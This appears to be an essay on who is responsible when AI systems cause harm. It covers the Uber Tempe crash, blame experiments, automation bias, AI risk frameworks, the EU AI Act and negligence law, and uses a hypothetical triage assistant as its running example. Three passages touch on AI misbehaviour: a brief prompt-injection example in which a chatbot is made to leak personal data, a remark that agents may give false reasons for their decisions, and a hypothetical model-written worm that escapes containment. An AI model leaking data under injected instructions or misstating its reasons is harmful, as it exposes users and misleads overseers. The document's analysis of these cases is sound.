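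Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons, and sent the case back. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate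 safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

Elish treats the Tempe crash as a likely example of a moral crumple zone, and notes that the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. But she was writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, and its findings make the example less clear-cut. Blaming Vasquez was reasonable because she could have stopped the car, but treating her lapse as the whole explanation was a mistake. By the causal test that Porter and colleagues use, Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was probably also a cause of the death, since Herzberg would probably have survived with it on. The NTSB's wording may have encouraged people to blame Vasquez alone, because it named one failure as the "probable cause" and listed the company's decisions as contributing factors.

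### Whom people blame in experiments

Vasquez and the software both failed to prevent the crash. Experiments can test whether people blame a human more than a machine when both make the same mistake. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most stories, one driver controlled the car while a second monitored it and could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The main comparisons in their three studies included 786, 382 and 586 participants.

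In some stories, the monitor wrongly took over and steered into the pedestrian. People mostly blamed the monitor, about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In others, as at Tempe, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in. In the first two studies, people then blamed the human more than the machine. In the second study, the machine's average rating was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human monitored it. These ratings combine blame with causal responsibility and treat the car and the company that made it as one, so the company also benefits from the human's presence.

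Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the result. In the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the difference disappeared. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that machine drivers received more blame than human drivers across different situations. So people do not favour machines in general. The reduction in blame for the machine that Awad and colleagues found arises when a human and a machine share control and both fail.

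Blame and payment can also fall on different parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes survey work by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm from machines but expected developers to pay more. It also cites Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people. A user may therefore take much of the blame while a company pays most of the money, which is roughly what happened after Tempe.

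### Where blame goes when the AI cannot take it

In their own experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors online. Each judged two of four stories: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed someone with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100 percentage points of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.
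2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100 points again among the other three.
3. They learned some rules for turning fault into damages, and divided the points once more while a calculator showed who would pay what.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. Some thought the system had acted independently. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data and none to the company, saying the company had not been "directly involved". Killoran and Park were worried about this excuse.

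Nguyen and colleagues then tracked the AI system's share of the blame in the second phase. They call it "leakage" when blame moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Leakage occurred in 73% of the relevant cases by one measure and 27% by another.

The two measures start from different ideas of where the AI system's share ought to go. The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should take all of it, much as an employer is liable for an employee's mistakes. The 27% figure assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion, which is how American courts often divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. If *a* is the AI system's original share, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the deployer's shares before and after, then:

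- absolute leakage = *a* − (*D*₂ − *D*₁)
- proportional leakage = 100*D*₁ / (100 − *a*) − *D*₂

Three participants began with the same division for the manuscript story: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then revised it in different ways:

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
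| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | None (deployer took 8 points extra) |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

P099 only scaled up the original answer but counts towards the 73%. P033 took points away from the deployer and counts towards both figures. The 73% therefore includes many people who may not have wanted to protect the company.

The proportional measure has the opposite weakness. In two of the four stories, the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. Suppose a participant first gave 20% of the blame to the victim, nothing to the deployer, 70% to the user and 10% to the AI system, and later gave 22% to the victim and 78% to the user. The victim and the user would have taken on all the AI system's blame, but the proportional measure would show no leakage, because scaling up the deployer's 0% still gives 0%. The 27% figure is better evidence that people turned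 against victims and users, and the 73% figure is better evidence of how much a deployer could gain if it were not legally responsible for its system.

Neither figure predicts how often this would happen in court. Real jurors never see the AI system on the verdict form, so they do not give it a share and then take it back. They also hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another, while these participants read short descriptions. Everyone in the second phase learned that the AI system could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how many people would have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The leakage figures come from only 97 judgements by 74 people. The experiment does show that some people who blame an AI system will not pass that blame to the company behind it unless someone tells them to.

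### Can a human overseer do the job?

It is fair to blame an overseer only if a person can do what the role requires. Organisations often present a human check as the last safeguard against an unreliable system, but the NTSB's review of the research suggests that this safeguard is often weak.

The NTSB attributes Vasquez's inattention to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents. The NTSB had found overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so an overseer can become worse at catching a system's failures as the system gets more reliable. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about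 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times.

Elish adds that skills fade when a machine does the work. An overseer who suddenly has to take over may be out of practice as well as surprised, as the Air France pilots were. US certification standards can hide this problem because they treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, whether or not pilots can use that time well. Google decided that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" in its self-driving cars and stopped trying to build cars that would need a person to take over.

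The nurse in the triage case faces a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over other evidence. The research the NTSB cites is mostly about people who watch machines for failures, so it is weaker evidence about someone who checks one recommendation at a time. The nurse also has minutes rather than seconds to decide, and can talk to the patient. But the errors may be just as rare. If the assistant gives a low rank to one in 50 patients having a heart attack without chest pain, and the nurse sees one such patient a week, the nurse will encounter that error about once a year.

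Training and authority are not enough to prevent an overseer from failing, as the Tempe crash shows. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, a clear view of the road and full authority to brake, but nothing in the car kept her attention on the road. NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. Other overseers could still fail because organisations give them too little training, time or authority, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's idea of meaningful human control depends on someone who has all three. Three Mile Island supports this explanation, since better gauges might have prevented the operators' mistake.

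After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. The NTSB said that the second person and the camera system began to address the failures of supervision. The measures are sensible, but it is hard to say how well they work because Uber also restricted its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

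Uber also improved the software. In the company's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, so no one would have had to intervene. When engineers can remove a known weakness like this, doing so is safer than asking a person to watch for it.

An organisation that relies on a person to catch a system's remaining weaknesses can test whether that person does. Uber used motorised dummies in training to imitate people stepping into the road, but the drivers were expecting trouble, so this did not test how they would react on their 73rd uneventful loop. A hospital could add invented patients with wrong rankings to the nurse's ordinary shifts and count how many the nurse corrects. If nurses miss most of them, the managers know the check does not work and would share the blame for the next missed heart attack if they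 kept relying on it.

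## How do risk-management standards divide duties among developers, deployers and users?

A hospital could easily assume that the vendor is responsible for checking whether nurses catch wrong rankings, while the vendor assumes the hospital is. Several published frameworks list work of this kind. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is law, though its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. These frameworks largely agree on what needs doing, but differ in whether and how far they divide the work between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it.

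### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI risk-management framework in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions with 72 outcomes, such as a written record of who does what. Each organisation decides which outcomes matter to it and how to reach them.

*Govern* covers the whole organisation. Managers set policies, decide how much risk to accept, assign roles, train staff and plan for faults in other companies' software and data. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. In the triage case, the laboratory, the vendor and the hospital would each do this separately.

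*Map* means describing the setting in which the system will work, including its purpose, its limits, the people it could harm and how humans will oversee it. A good description of the triage assistant would combine the vendor's knowledge of heart attacks without chest pain with the hospital's knowledge of its night staffing. NIST acknowledges that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot see or control the rest.

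*Measure* means testing the system under conditions like those of actual use and tracking its risks over time. NIST wants people who did not build the system to take part. *Manage* means acting on the results. If tests reveal the one-in-50 error with heart attacks, the vendor has to decide whether to fix the weakness, warn buyers about it or withdraw the product. Someone must also be able to switch the system off, and someone must monitor it after delivery.

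NIST addresses its framework's 72 outcomes to "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active part in a system's life. An appendix describes typical tasks for designers, deployers, testers and others, but NIST does not assign any outcome to the developer rather than the deployer. It treats deciding whether AI is the right tool as a joint responsibility. Not dividing the outcomes is understandable, since the framework is meant for banks, hospitals and laboratories alike and NIST cannot know what their contracts say. But the vendor and the hospital could both follow it in good faith and each expect the other to test the assistant on the hospital's patients.

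### What an ISO certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It must then compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any it omits. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. One control requires it to allocate responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers and customers. This is closer to a division of duties than the NIST framework provides, but the organisation seeking certification decides the allocation, and its customers may not have agreed to it.

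ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, to AI. In the process it describes, an organisation first decides what counts as an acceptable risk, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, treats the ones it will not accept, and keeps reviewing the results. The standard gives guidance, not requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found that the vendor's management system met the standard, but not that any particular product is safe. The vendor could record the one-in-50 weakness, accept it under its own written policy and keep its certificate. The certificate also has a stated scope, which might cover the vendor's customer-service chatbot but not the triage assistant. A hospital that relies on a certificate should therefore read the scope and ask for the test results.

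### The AI Act's binding division

The AI Act names emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The vendor would be the provider of the assistant, and Articles 9 to 17 set out most of its duties:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep the assessment up to date throughout the product's life.
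- **Data and records (Articles 10 to 12).** Its data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting the product is for. It must write technical documentation before selling the assistant and build in automatic logs.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** It must tell the hospital what the assistant can do, how accurate it is and which known circumstances make it risky.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** It must design the assistant so that a person can understand its limits, resist automation bias, overrule it and stop it. The vendor can build these safeguards in or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.
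- **Accuracy and quality (Articles 15 to 17).** The assistant must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The vendor needs a quality management system that says which managers and staff answer for what.

Article 26 gives the hospital several duties, none of which falls on the nurse personally. The hospital must use the assistant according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the assistant, keep the logs for at least six months and, if the assistant appears dangerous, stop using it and alert the vendor. It must also make sure that any input data it controls suit the assistant's purpose.

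The laboratory, as the developer of a general-purpose model, has more limited duties. It must provide documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. The Act also requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

This division is much clearer than NIST's. The vendor must make oversight possible and the hospital must staff it, but neither article expressly requires anyone to measure whether the overseer catches errors. If the vendor specified that a nurse must confirm every low ranking, and the hospital trained a nurse to do so, both might believe they had complied even if the nurse missed most of the mistakes.

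A deployer can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), this happens when the deployer sells or uses a system under its own brand, substantially modifies it, or turns it to a high-risk use. A hospital that retrained the assistant on its own records might take on these duties, depending on whether the vendor had planned for that change when it assessed the product. A hospital that used a general chatbot to rank its emergency patients would more clearly take on the full set of duties, but would have none of a provider's test results.

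When this happens, the original provider must normally hand over information and cooperate. But it does not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company can therefore reduce its duties by adding one sentence to its terms of use, even if it expects some customers to ignore that sentence.

### Later dates and missing standards

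Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, and the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

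The triage assistant could belong to both groups, because the Act lists emergency triage and the software may also count as a medical device. The earlier date would presumably apply. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for longer than one that waits until January.

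The delay was partly due to a lack of harmonised standards, European standards that turn the Act's general requirements into technical detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

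The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, came out in October 2026 and covers quality management systems, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The rest were still in development that month. The vendor can now consult a harmonised standard on quality management, but not one that specifies what the Act's "acceptable" risk or "appropriate" accuracy would mean for a product that ranks heart attacks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not carry the same presumption of conformity with the Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

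The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The delay gives these bodies considerable influence, because their standards will largely determine how much care the law requires. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the bodies draft them.

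### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, starts from the question that NIST leaves open. According to CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), NIST defines what to do, and the new framework defines who does it. CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers and wants exactly one accountable party for each component within them:

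1. **Business and usage:** the organisation's rules, legal compliance and decisions about where to use AI.
2. **Information:** the data that the system and its users can reach.
3. **Application:** the product that people actually use.
4. **Platform:** the computers and services that run the model.
5. **Model provider:** the underlying model and its training data.

CoSAI's main example is a customer-service chatbot connected to a database of personal details. An attacker types instructions that make the chatbot reveal those details, a technique called prompt injection. The model's developer is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such instructions and for documenting the weakness. The cloud company is accountable for isolating its customers from one another, and the application developer for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using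 the chatbot is accountable for its decision about which data the chatbot could access. If the companies blame one another, investigators can use this division of duties to ask which layer's controls failed.

This is a useful way to organise an investigation, but CoSAI's tables do not always follow its rule. The hospital would probably buy the triage assistant as a managed application, and for that arrangement the summary table marks the customer's part as "shared" in four of the five layers. Elsewhere the same layer is "customer-owned" in the customer's row and "provider-managed" in the provider's, although CoSAI defines each label to mean that the party it names owns the layer.

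CoSAI's treatment of fine-tuning is also questionable. It makes the application developer responsible for doing the work and the model's developer accountable for it. In the triage case, the laboratory would be accountable for the vendor's training on patient records that the laboratory may never have seen. Zhang argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning can change a model's limits and risks, and that liability law is wrong to treat it as ordinary use. If Zhang is right, the vendor should answer for what its training changed, and the laboratory for weaknesses the model already had.

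CoSAI also assigns accountability according to how autonomous a system is, on a scale from L0 to L5. The user or the user's organisation is mainly accountable at the two lowest levels, where the system only informs people or takes single steps on request. The application developer is mainly accountable at the next two, where the system carries out approved plans or works under supervision. At the top, the agent platform's supplier and the application developer share accountability, while the user's organisation still sets the limits.

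On this scale, a triage assistant that shows the nurse a ranking is at L0, so the hospital or the nurse would be mainly accountable. If the assistant moved patients up and down the queue while the nurse watched, it would be at L3, and the vendor would be mainly accountable. The vendor therefore has a reason to describe its product as providing "information only". In practice, the two cases may differ little, because automation bias can lead the nurse to follow the ranking anyway.

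Accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum, and CoSAI cannot supply one. Its framework binds nobody until a regulator adopts it or parties write it into a contract. Its contributors include Meta, Anthropic, IBM and Cisco, which mostly sell AI or related services. Their involvement does not make the division of duties wrong, but nobody represents the patient in it.

Duties can also get lost inside a single company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models helps with this problem of many hands by requiring developers of the most capable models to assign four roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

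### The triage case, duty by duty

The table below combines the frameworks and treats the AI Act's high-risk rules as if they already applied. "Disputed" means that two parties could each reasonably think the other holds the duty.

| Duty | Laboratory | Vendor | Hospital | Nurse | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the general model's weaknesses | Documents them | Reads the documents and asks for more | – | – | Laboratory |
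| Test the assistant for missed heart attacks | Tests the model for general use | Tests the finished product | – | – | Vendor |
| Warn the hospital about weaknesses | – | Puts them in the instructions | Passes them on to staff | – | Vendor |
| Test the assistant on this hospital's patients | – | Uses data that suit the intended setting | Monitors the assistant in use | – | **Disputed** |
| Choose the cut-off score | – | Sets the default | Adjusts the settings | – | **Disputed** |
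| Retest when the laboratory updates its model | Publishes version notes | Keeps its risk assessment current | Monitors for changes | – | **Disputed** |
| Staff and train the overseers | – | Says what oversight is needed | Provides people, time and training | Follows the training | Hospital |
| Measure whether nurses catch wrong rankings | – | Designs for oversight | Assigns the overseer | – | **Nobody** |
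| Report strange rankings | – | Investigates | Tells the vendor | Tells the hospital | Each in turn |
| Explain why the model ranked the patient low | – | – | Explains the assistant's part in the decision | – | **Nobody** |

The disputed duties mostly concern whether a product suits the place that uses it. The vendor must use data that represent the intended setting, but it sells to many hospitals and may have tested the assistant at only three of them. If the assistant performs badly at another hospital, the vendor could reasonably argue that monitoring is the hospital's job, and the hospital could reasonably argue that it bought a product that had already passed its tests. A patient might discover the problem before either of them does.

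Responsibility for a cut-off score is hard to assign because the score is both a safety feature and a business rule. CoSAI makes the company that supplies a managed application responsible for safety systems and the customer responsible for business rules. Lowering the score so that more patients count as urgent would catch more heart attacks but make everyone else wait longer, and the vendor has no obvious right to make that choice for the hospital.

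Under the AI Act, the vendor remains responsible for the assistant's risks after a model update, but it can retest the assistant only if it knows about the update. The vendor may also assume that the laboratory has tested the new version, while the laboratory assumes that its customers will test their own products. CoSAI (2026) gives a similar example in which a hospital must show regulators who validated a diagnostic tool and what happened when its underlying model changed.

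The last row covers explanations, which may be what the patient wants most. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The hospital could satisfy it by saying that the assistant suggested a low priority and a nurse agreed. Nobody has to find out why the model produced that ranking, which may be impossible.

A contract could settle most of the disputed rows. But Norhashim's *Responsibility for AI* reports on a Singapore roundtable where participants from industry, government and academia noted that customers with few developers to choose from may face take-it-or-leave-it terms. They also thought that unclear rules lead deployers to demand more information than they need from developers. For example, the hospital might receive 400 pages of documentation without learning about jaw pain.

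### Control, knowledge and the cheapest prevention

Most of these divisions rest on three principles. A duty should go to whoever controls the risk, whoever knows about it, or whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The third principle is familiar in the economic analysis of law, and its classic statement is in the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose 200 hospitals use the assistant, and the vendor could correct its weakness with heart attacks for €100,000, or €500 per hospital. If each hospital instead paid €60,000 a year for a second night nurse, the total would be €12 million a year, so the vendor should fix the assistant. But if the harm arose because one hospital's monitors recorded blood pressure in the wrong field, that hospital could correct the error in an afternoon, while the vendor might never discover it.

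The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost can do so only if it knows about the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds that in AI supply chains generally, as in the triage case, developers know the limits of their models and the organisations that use those models know the setting. A rule that puts every duty on one party therefore holds that party responsible for things it cannot see or change.

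One response is to assign the duty to whoever has the knowledge needed to carry it out. Another, which the AI Act mostly takes, is to require instructions and documentation that pass this knowledge to whoever has the duty. This works when the supplier knows about the risk and is honest. It works less well when commercial secrecy limits what the supplier shares, when the supplier has not noticed the risk, or when the risk arises only from the combination of several companies' parts. Reed and colleagues find all three problems in AI supply chains. In the last case, there is no knowledge to pass on until somebody tests the parts together.

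The participants in Singapore used analogies to approach the same problem. If a laboratory is like a steel supplier, it should answer for the quality of the steel but not for every bridge. If it is more like a brake maker, whose design choices affect how the finished car behaves, it should answer for much more. A general-purpose model seems closer to the brakes, since the laboratory shapes its behaviour in ways that the vendor cannot fully inspect or undo. Another analogy compared developers to universities, which do not answer for what their graduates do. This analogy is poor because a model, unlike a graduate, cannot answer for its mistakes.

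### Should operators or developers come first?

Chen's reasons for placing responsibility first on operators are partly political. Chen argues that clear lines of responsibility help the public to trust AI, and that officials who must answer for decisions they make with it cannot shift the blame to the machine. Making those who use AI bear the consequences also counters imbalances of power, in Chen's view.

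The first two points are convincing for the triage case. The patient knows which hospital they went to but may never learn which laboratory trained the model. The hospital also chose to use the assistant, so it should not be able to say the ranking was somebody else's decision. The argument about power is weaker. It applies to a large insurer that uses AI against its customers, but a small hospital may have far less power than the laboratory whose model it depends on.

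Experts in AI risk tend to place responsibility earlier in the AI supply chain. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

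General-purpose developers received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. So did governments, regulators and standards bodies as a group. Deployers were rated moderate to high for many risks. Users received at most a moderate rating, and members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 or 3, although the experts considered these two groups the most vulnerable. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing false information but the platform is the best place to intervene.

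The experts rated who should address a risk, not who should answer to a patient or pay after an accident, so these ratings do not refute Chen. A hospital can do almost nothing about many of the 24 risks, such as AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power. Each rating also combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. An expert could therefore give a laboratory a 5 because it has the best engineers, without thinking that it had done anything wrong.

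There are other reasons for caution. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Some had volunteered, and volunteers may worry about AI risk more than their colleagues do. More fundamentally, Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so better data would not settle it. The study is good evidence of what specialists think, but not of which rule would prevent the most harm.

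The two positions are fairly compatible if the duty to answer for harm and the duty to prevent it can belong to different parties. The hospital can be the first to answer to the patient, while the vendor and the laboratory keep duties to test, warn and repair that they cannot pass down the supply chain. Reed and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for regulated businesses such as banks, in which the business stays primarily responsible and its suppliers also answer according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none may take it, so this arrangement works only if each party's share is written down.

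### Agents that choose their own suppliers

Recording each party's share of responsibility is harder when an AI agent decides how to do a job. Reed and colleagues call this solution autonomy and distinguish it from goal autonomy, which stays with the human. Suppose the hospital replaces the assistant with an agent and tells it to shorten waiting times. The agent reads the rankings, uses a booking tool from one company and a second agent from another, and moves the patient with the aching jaw to a clinic the next morning.

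The hospital set a reasonable goal, and the vendor supplied an agent that pursued it. The booking tool correctly made the appointment it received. The second agent may have treated the vendor's label "low priority" as "safe to postpone", which the vendor did not mean. Nobody at the hospital chose the second agent or knew it was involved. The vendor's agent selected it while the patient was waiting, so the duty table has no column for the company that made it.

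Reed and colleagues think the comparison between AI agents and employees fails because agents are less predictable. An employee might also hire a bad subcontractor, and employers have long answered for what their staff do. But an agent may mistake a correlation for a cause or tolerate risks that the organisation would not, and the reasons it gives for a decision may not be the real ones. Its behaviour can also drift as it accumulates interactions, so a test before delivery may be a poor guide to how it will act six months later.

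For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI advises organisations to demand contract clauses that make the platform's supplier accountable for outcomes. Such a clause cannot bind a company that the agent found by itself. CoSAI also wants a record of each agent's identity, the tools it used, its messages to other agents, and any time a person overruled it. With that record, the hospital could at least find out who was involved.

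The hospital could also limit the agent to a list of approved tools and suppliers. It would then know all the parties before the first patient arrived and could agree with each of them on who tests what. The agent would be less useful because it could no longer find better tools by itself, but that is probably acceptable in an emergency department.

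## When is a developer or deployer negligent, and does following a standard protect it?

If the triage patient sues, a court will compare what the laboratory, the vendor and the hospital did with what each should have done. In common-law countries such as the United States, the usual claim for an accidental injury is negligence. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists what a claimant must prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough link between the conduct and the harm, and an injury. The claimant must show that each is more likely than not. A defendant can offer its compliance with a published standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, but this evidence is rarely conclusive.

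### What the patient must prove

Duty is usually the easiest element to prove. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The vendor sells a product for ranking patients, so it can foresee the risk to them, and it matters little that the patient had no contract with it. The laboratory has a better argument that it owed the patient no duty, because it sells a general-purpose model and may not have known that anyone would use it in an emergency department. Choi thinks some courts might find that a developer owes no duty to such distant victims.

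The duty also covers work before release. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable for careless containment even though it had not sold the model to anyone.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The test is objective, so a hobbyist and a paid expert who build the same kind of model must both know what a reasonably prudent modeller would know. Neither has to use new research that few people have adopted. If competent modellers routinely check how a medical system performs on unusual symptoms, a vendor that skipped the check cannot excuse itself by saying its engineers never thought of it.

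The patient needs the vendor's records to show what the engineers did. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, notes that a claimant can sue several companies at once and use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, to find out who controlled what. But that helps only people who know they have a claim, and NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) points out that victims may not recognise that an AI system led to the harm.

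Och expects causation to be the hardest element in AI cases. The patient must show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. Suppose cardiologists testify that prompt treatment prevents permanent damage in 40 percent of such patients. This patient's heart would then probably have suffered anyway, and the ordinary claim fails, although the delay took away a real chance of recovery. At 60 percent, the same evidence would support the claim. (Some US states let patients recover for the lost chance itself.)

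The vendor could also argue that the nurse would have ranked the patient low without any help, since nausea and an aching jaw can look minor. If the laboratory has updated its model three times since that night, nobody may be able to run the version that produced the ranking. Och advises companies to keep records of versions and human reviews because such records can settle these arguments early.

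Negligence also requires a close enough link between the carelessness and the harm, which lawyers call proximate cause. Choi explains that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. This is much less foresight than Matthias demanded when he argued that makers could not be responsible for errors they could not predict. Any vendor of a triage tool can foresee that it will sometimes rank an urgent patient too low. A vendor that says its system is too unpredictable to control is closer to admitting negligence than defending itself, because it chose to release the system without proper controls.

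A more promising defence is that the nurse's decision came between the ranking and the harm. Och expects courts to disagree about this. Some may hold that overreliance on a machine breaks the chain of causation, while others may find the overreliance foreseeable, especially if the warnings were poor. The second view fits the triage case better, since automation bias is well known and the vendor designed the assistant for busy nurses. The laboratory could argue more persuasively that the vendor's additional training had changed the model's behaviour. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn, however, that foreseeability is flexible, and that judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

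The last element is damage, and a permanently damaged heart clearly qualifies. Careless conduct that injures nobody does not create liability, so if a passing doctor had noticed the patient in time, the vendor would owe nothing despite its poor testing. Courts also often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, so a claim from someone who only lost a day's wages in the waiting room would probably fail.

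### The Learned Hand test

The best-known test for how much the vendor should have spent on finding the weakness comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Under this test, leaving out the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

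Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is with the amount of expected loss that the precaution prevents:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Here *P*₀ is the probability without the precaution and *P*₁ the probability with it. Suppose the vendor could monitor the assistant's rankings at all its hospitals for $2 million. Monitoring would reduce the chance that patients suffer losses of $100 million from 4% to 1%.

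- Expected loss without monitoring: 4% × $100 million = $4 million
- Expected loss with monitoring: 1% × $100 million = $1 million
- Expected loss prevented: $3 million

Monitoring costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected loss, so leaving it out is negligent. Now suppose the vendor does monitor, and could spend another $2 million on having doctors review every low ranking, which would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The review would prevent only $500,000 of expected loss, so skipping it is not negligent. If an accident then happens, the injured patients recover nothing from the vendor under this rule.

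The probabilities in this calculation are hard to estimate. Monitoring has to cut the risk by two percentage points to justify its $2 million cost. If the vendor's expert persuades the jury that monitoring would have cut the risk only from 4% to 2.5%, it would have prevented $1.5 million of expected loss, and leaving it out was reasonable under the formula. When a product has been on sale for only a year, nobody may know which figure is right. Judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, and juries seldom do the calculation. The formula is still useful because it makes the lawyers argue about what a particular precaution would have achieved.

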